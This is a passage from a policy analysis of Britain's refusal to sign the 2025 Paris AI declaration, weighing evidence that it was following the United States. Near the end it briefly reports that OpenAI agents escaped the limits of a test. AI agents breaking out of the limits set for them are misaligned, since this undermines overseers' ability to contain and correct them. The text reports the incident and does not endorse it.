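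The two replies differ slightly. Vallance said the text fell short, while Clark said the negotiation failed over particular parts of it. Both could be true if Britain asked for additions and other governments rejected them. But Clark did not say which parts she meant, or whether Britain wanted to add or remove words.

Two Liberal Democrat peers pressed Vallance in person on 29 April, during a session on AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was going backwards, given that it had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul communiqué. Vallance said it was "most certainly not" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. Baroness Kramer then asked why Britain had not signed the Paris declaration and which words the government had wanted to remove.

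Vallance said he would be "very happy to write" to Kramer with "the precise details". This is the closest any minister came to promising a specific answer, and it suggests he thought one existed. He also did not dispute her premise. If Britain had objected only to omissions, he could have said so at the time, though he may just have been avoiding a detailed reply without his papers.

No public copy of Vallance's promised letter to Kramer has been found. He may have sent it without publishing it, but the public does not have the details he offered.

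On 7 July, Lord Effingham asked Baroness Twycross, then a minister in the culture department, about the refusal. Twycross (2025) replied by letter on 24 July, repeating the February explanation nearly word for word. She added that the government still planned to legislate on AI and wanted any law to fit within a broader global approach to AI security, but she did not connect either point to a clause of the Paris statement.

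Kyle gave none of these later answers. Other ministers did, but they quoted no British wording and did not say which security question the signatories should have addressed or which international body should have taken on which task.

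## Whether Britain was following the United States

On the day of the refusal, reporters asked Number 10 whether Britain was simply following the United States. The government denied it, but the suspicion has persisted. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, and some of it emerged only a year later, when both countries endorsed the next summit's declaration.

### What the Americans objected to

US Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit on 11 February that he was not there "to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity" (Shivaram, 2025).

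US Vice President JD Vance mainly argued that heavy regulation would hold the AI industry back. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said the US would be the "partner of choice" for countries expanding their use of AI. According to Newsday (2025), he complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology firms.

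CSIS reports that JD Vance criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green think he probably had Britain's Online Safety Act in mind too. If so, Britain had a reason to placate Washington but also had its own law to defend.

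Vance's views overlapped with parts of the Paris statement. He warned that large companies ask for regulation that keeps out smaller competitors, and he wanted AI to raise wages instead of replacing workers. Tasioulas and colleagues point out that the signatories made similar commitments on market concentration and jobs.

Accounts of US objections to the text itself come from the press and think tanks. In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that Washington had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the UN. CSIS lists multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment as the reported US complaints. The final text omitted existential risk but kept references to the environment and the UN.

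### The case that Britain followed

The simplest evidence that Britain was following the United States is that both governments refused to sign the declaration on the same day, and no other G7 member refused. The order of events also fits. Kyle was still describing negotiations on 10 February, and by early the next afternoon LBC was citing reports that Britain would not sign after the US had raised concerns about the wording.

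But two governments with separate objections might both have waited until the text was final. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Britain had a motive to stay close to Washington. President Donald Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, including Britain's. The BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate, because it wanted good relations with Trump while building closer ties with the EU. Refusing to sign a non-binding statement would have been an easy way to avoid another disagreement. However, every EU member state faced the same tariffs and signed, so the trade dispute can explain Britain's decision only if Britain had some further reason to feel more exposed.

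A Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little room "but to be downstream of the US". The remark shows that at least one member of the governing party found it plausible that Britain was following the United States, but not that ministers acted for that reason.

The claim that Britain was following the United States has some substance. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, note that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI development, and that Britain cannot be sure on what terms it will have access to their systems. The AI Security Institute depends on such access for its tests. In 2026, it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, a privilege that a British government would not want to put at risk.

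Tasioulas and colleagues write that the refusal appears to reflect both strategic alignment with the US and an existing British preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's, but they cite no inside account of the decision. A government with that preference could have reached the American position without following the US.

There is better evidence for the second cause. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a week before Trump took office. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes Labour as committed to a "growth-maximising" approach to AI and argues that the party's approach to regulation only makes sense in that context. Number 10's talk of "opportunity" on the day of Vance's speech therefore had a British origin, even if the word also suited the Trump administration.

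The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal for reasons that the government had not given. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, raised the industry's energy needs and told the BBC he hoped the decision meant that the government would explore "more pragmatic solutions" while keeping opportunities to work closely with American partners. In those remarks he did not mention national security or clearer global governance, the government's stated concerns. Flagg was speaking for companies with a commercial interest in American ties, so his support shows who expected to benefit from the decision but is weak evidence of why ministers made it.

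### The denial and the case for separate reasons

Number 10 denied that Britain was following the United States. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a spokesperson told the BBC. When Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, whether Britain had sided with the new American administration, he answered no and said "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC.

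Number 10 also claimed not to know the American reasons. This is hard to accept literally, because American objections to the wording were already public the day before, when Kyle called the US an "unignorable force". The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally explained its position. Even if British officials knew the objections in detail, that would not show that they had adopted them.

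The decision could have been about both "the US" and "our own national interest". A minister could sincerely believe that good relations with Washington served Britain's interest because of trade, defence or access to AI models.

A better argument for the government is that the two countries reportedly had opposite complaints about the declaration. CSIS concludes that they declined to sign "for very different reasons". The US reportedly thought the text said too much about international cooperation, whereas Britain said it was not clear enough about global governance. The US wanted no mention of existential risk, while Britain wanted more on serious threats. A revised text that satisfied Britain might therefore have been even less acceptable to the US.

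CSIS takes the British reasons from a spokesperson's statement to the Financial Times, so this argument can show only that the official explanations differ, which nobody disputes, and not that the British one is true.

Britain's other agreements in Paris are more useful evidence than its explanations, because they are actions. Britain joined a coalition on sustainable AI and agreed to a statement on AI and gender, two subjects close to those that the US reportedly disliked. It therefore probably did not share the American objections to environmental and inclusive language. The agreements are weaker evidence of whether Britain was willing to defy Washington, because the leaders' statement was the summit's most prominent text and the one the US was known to oppose.

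### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Three days after the refusal, Kyle announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Critics quickly connected the two decisions. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

The clearest change was that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would handle these issues through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination in AI systems. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

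Much else about the institute stayed the same. Kyle wrote that the new name "better reflects" its existing focus on serious risks. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

Hogarth's remark is broadly right, but Meyer points out that the institute had also worked on social harms under Rishi Sunak's government and had invited grant applications on them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that dropping this work risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, agreed with Hogarth that the institute had always concentrated mainly on extreme risks, but concluded from this that the new name achieved little (ITIF, *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, 2025).

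Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI escaping human control. Kyle's letter to Onwurah ten days later suggests otherwise, because it said that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". Washington had reportedly wanted to keep a similar subject out of the Paris statement.

The renaming therefore brought Britain closer to the US only in dropping bias and free speech from the institute's remit, which suited an administration that objected to "ideological bias" in AI. Continuing to study loss of control did not follow Vance's lead. The timing proves little either way, because ministers would probably have needed more than three days to arrange a new remit and a joint team with the Home Office, so they had most likely planned the change before the summit.

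Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute before the US renamed its own, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, nevertheless treats Britain's refusal to sign and its renaming of the institute as parts of one turn towards American priorities. She reports that the two countries proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without success. But she also notes that Britain helped to lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, in which the US did not take part.

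### What Britain signed in New Delhi

At the next summit, in February 2026, Britain and the United States again took the same position, this time endorsing the declaration. The published text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists them among the 87 countries that endorsed it, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also reports that the US and China endorsed it.

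The United States still opposed global governance of AI despite its endorsement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director and leader of the American delegation, told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI" in his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and said the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintained an atmosphere of fear.

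Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US may be willing to support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal international structures. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the Paris statement was not binding either. However, the New Delhi text was much more explicit about being voluntary, using the word "voluntary" ten times. Its drafters also left out most of what the US had reportedly disliked in Paris.

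| Subject | Objection in 2025 | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN | The US reportedly wanted no mention | Commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Not mentioned |
| Environment | The US reportedly wanted no mention of AI's impact | AI to be sustainable "for people and the planet" | Support for energy-efficient AI, given its demands on energy and natural resources |
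| Existential risk | The US reportedly wanted no mention | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Global governance | Britain wanted more practical clarity | General support for coordination | The word "governance" does not appear |
| National security | Britain wanted harder questions addressed | Not mentioned; "secure" appears in lists of adjectives | Not mentioned; a short section on secure and trusted AI |

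The New Delhi declaration was hardly an improvement by the standards Britain had set in 2025. Its signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and said that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. They did not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, or say which international body should do what. If such omissions were enough to stop Britain signing in Paris, they should have been a problem in New Delhi too.

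One possible defence is that the new text at least gave security its own section, and said so little about global governance that it raised no expectations on the subject that it then failed to meet. Another is that Kyle had left the technology department five months earlier, and Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the delegation. Britain may also have been reluctant to disappoint a second host. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, had promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits, according to Parallel Parliament.

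Even so, the New Delhi declaration is the strongest evidence against taking the official explanation of the Paris refusal at face value. It is weaker evidence that Britain was following Washington, because it also suited Britain's own priorities. The declaration concentrated on spreading the use of AI, and the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) described British aims for the summit in terms of growth, jobs and public services. A government that cared mainly about growth could have found this declaration easier to sign than the Paris one, whatever the Americans did.

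### The AI bill and later ties with the US

Just before the refusal, Kyle said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones. Such a law would have been the clearest sign of independence from Washington. In her July 2025 letter, Twycross still promised legislation, but said that it would "minimise burden on businesses".

By November the commitment was vaguer. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records a minister telling the Lords that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill". She said that existing regulators covered AI in their own fields. One peer complained that Labour had continued the previous government's policy of "wait and see". Another suggested that not introducing a bill would show the influence of large technology companies.

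The delay spared Britain an argument with Washington, but that is weak evidence that Washington caused it. The Conservatives had also put off legislation while Joe Biden's more cautious administration was in power. Ministers also had domestic reasons to wait, including a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over copyright. Pressure for stronger oversight has continued. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked Narayan for an update on AI safety after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test.

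Britain meanwhile built closer technology ties with the US. On the day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. In September 2025, the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal to cooperate on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. These agreements are consistent with Britain having refused to sign in Paris to please Washington, but any British government that wanted American investment would have hoped for them.

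Through all this, ministers do not seem to have reconsidered the Paris decision in public.

### Two meanings of "following"

Whether Britain followed the US depends partly on what "followed" means. If it means that Britain adopted American policy, the evidence is mostly against it. Britain joined an environmental coalition in Paris, kept studying loss of control over AI and helped to lead international tests that the US skipped. Clark also told Parliament that Britain remained active on AI at the UN, and Kratsios later attacked the UN's dialogue on AI.

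"Following" could also mean only that Britain did not want to oppose Washington over a prominent but non-binding text. None of those facts rules this out, because a government can disagree with an ally on technical work while avoiding a public split at a leaders' summit. It would also explain why Britain signed in New Delhi, where the US was willing to sign and Britain's earlier objections were no longer an obstacle. But Britain's own preference for growth would explain that almost as well.

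The tariffs, the renaming, the delayed bill and the later technology agreements are compatible with either explanation. Records of the wording Britain proposed to the French, and of its exchanges with Washington before 11 February, would do more to show which is right. A serious British proposal on security, made before the American objections became known, would strongly support Kyle's account. If Britain had been ready to sign until the US objected, his account would be very hard to defend.
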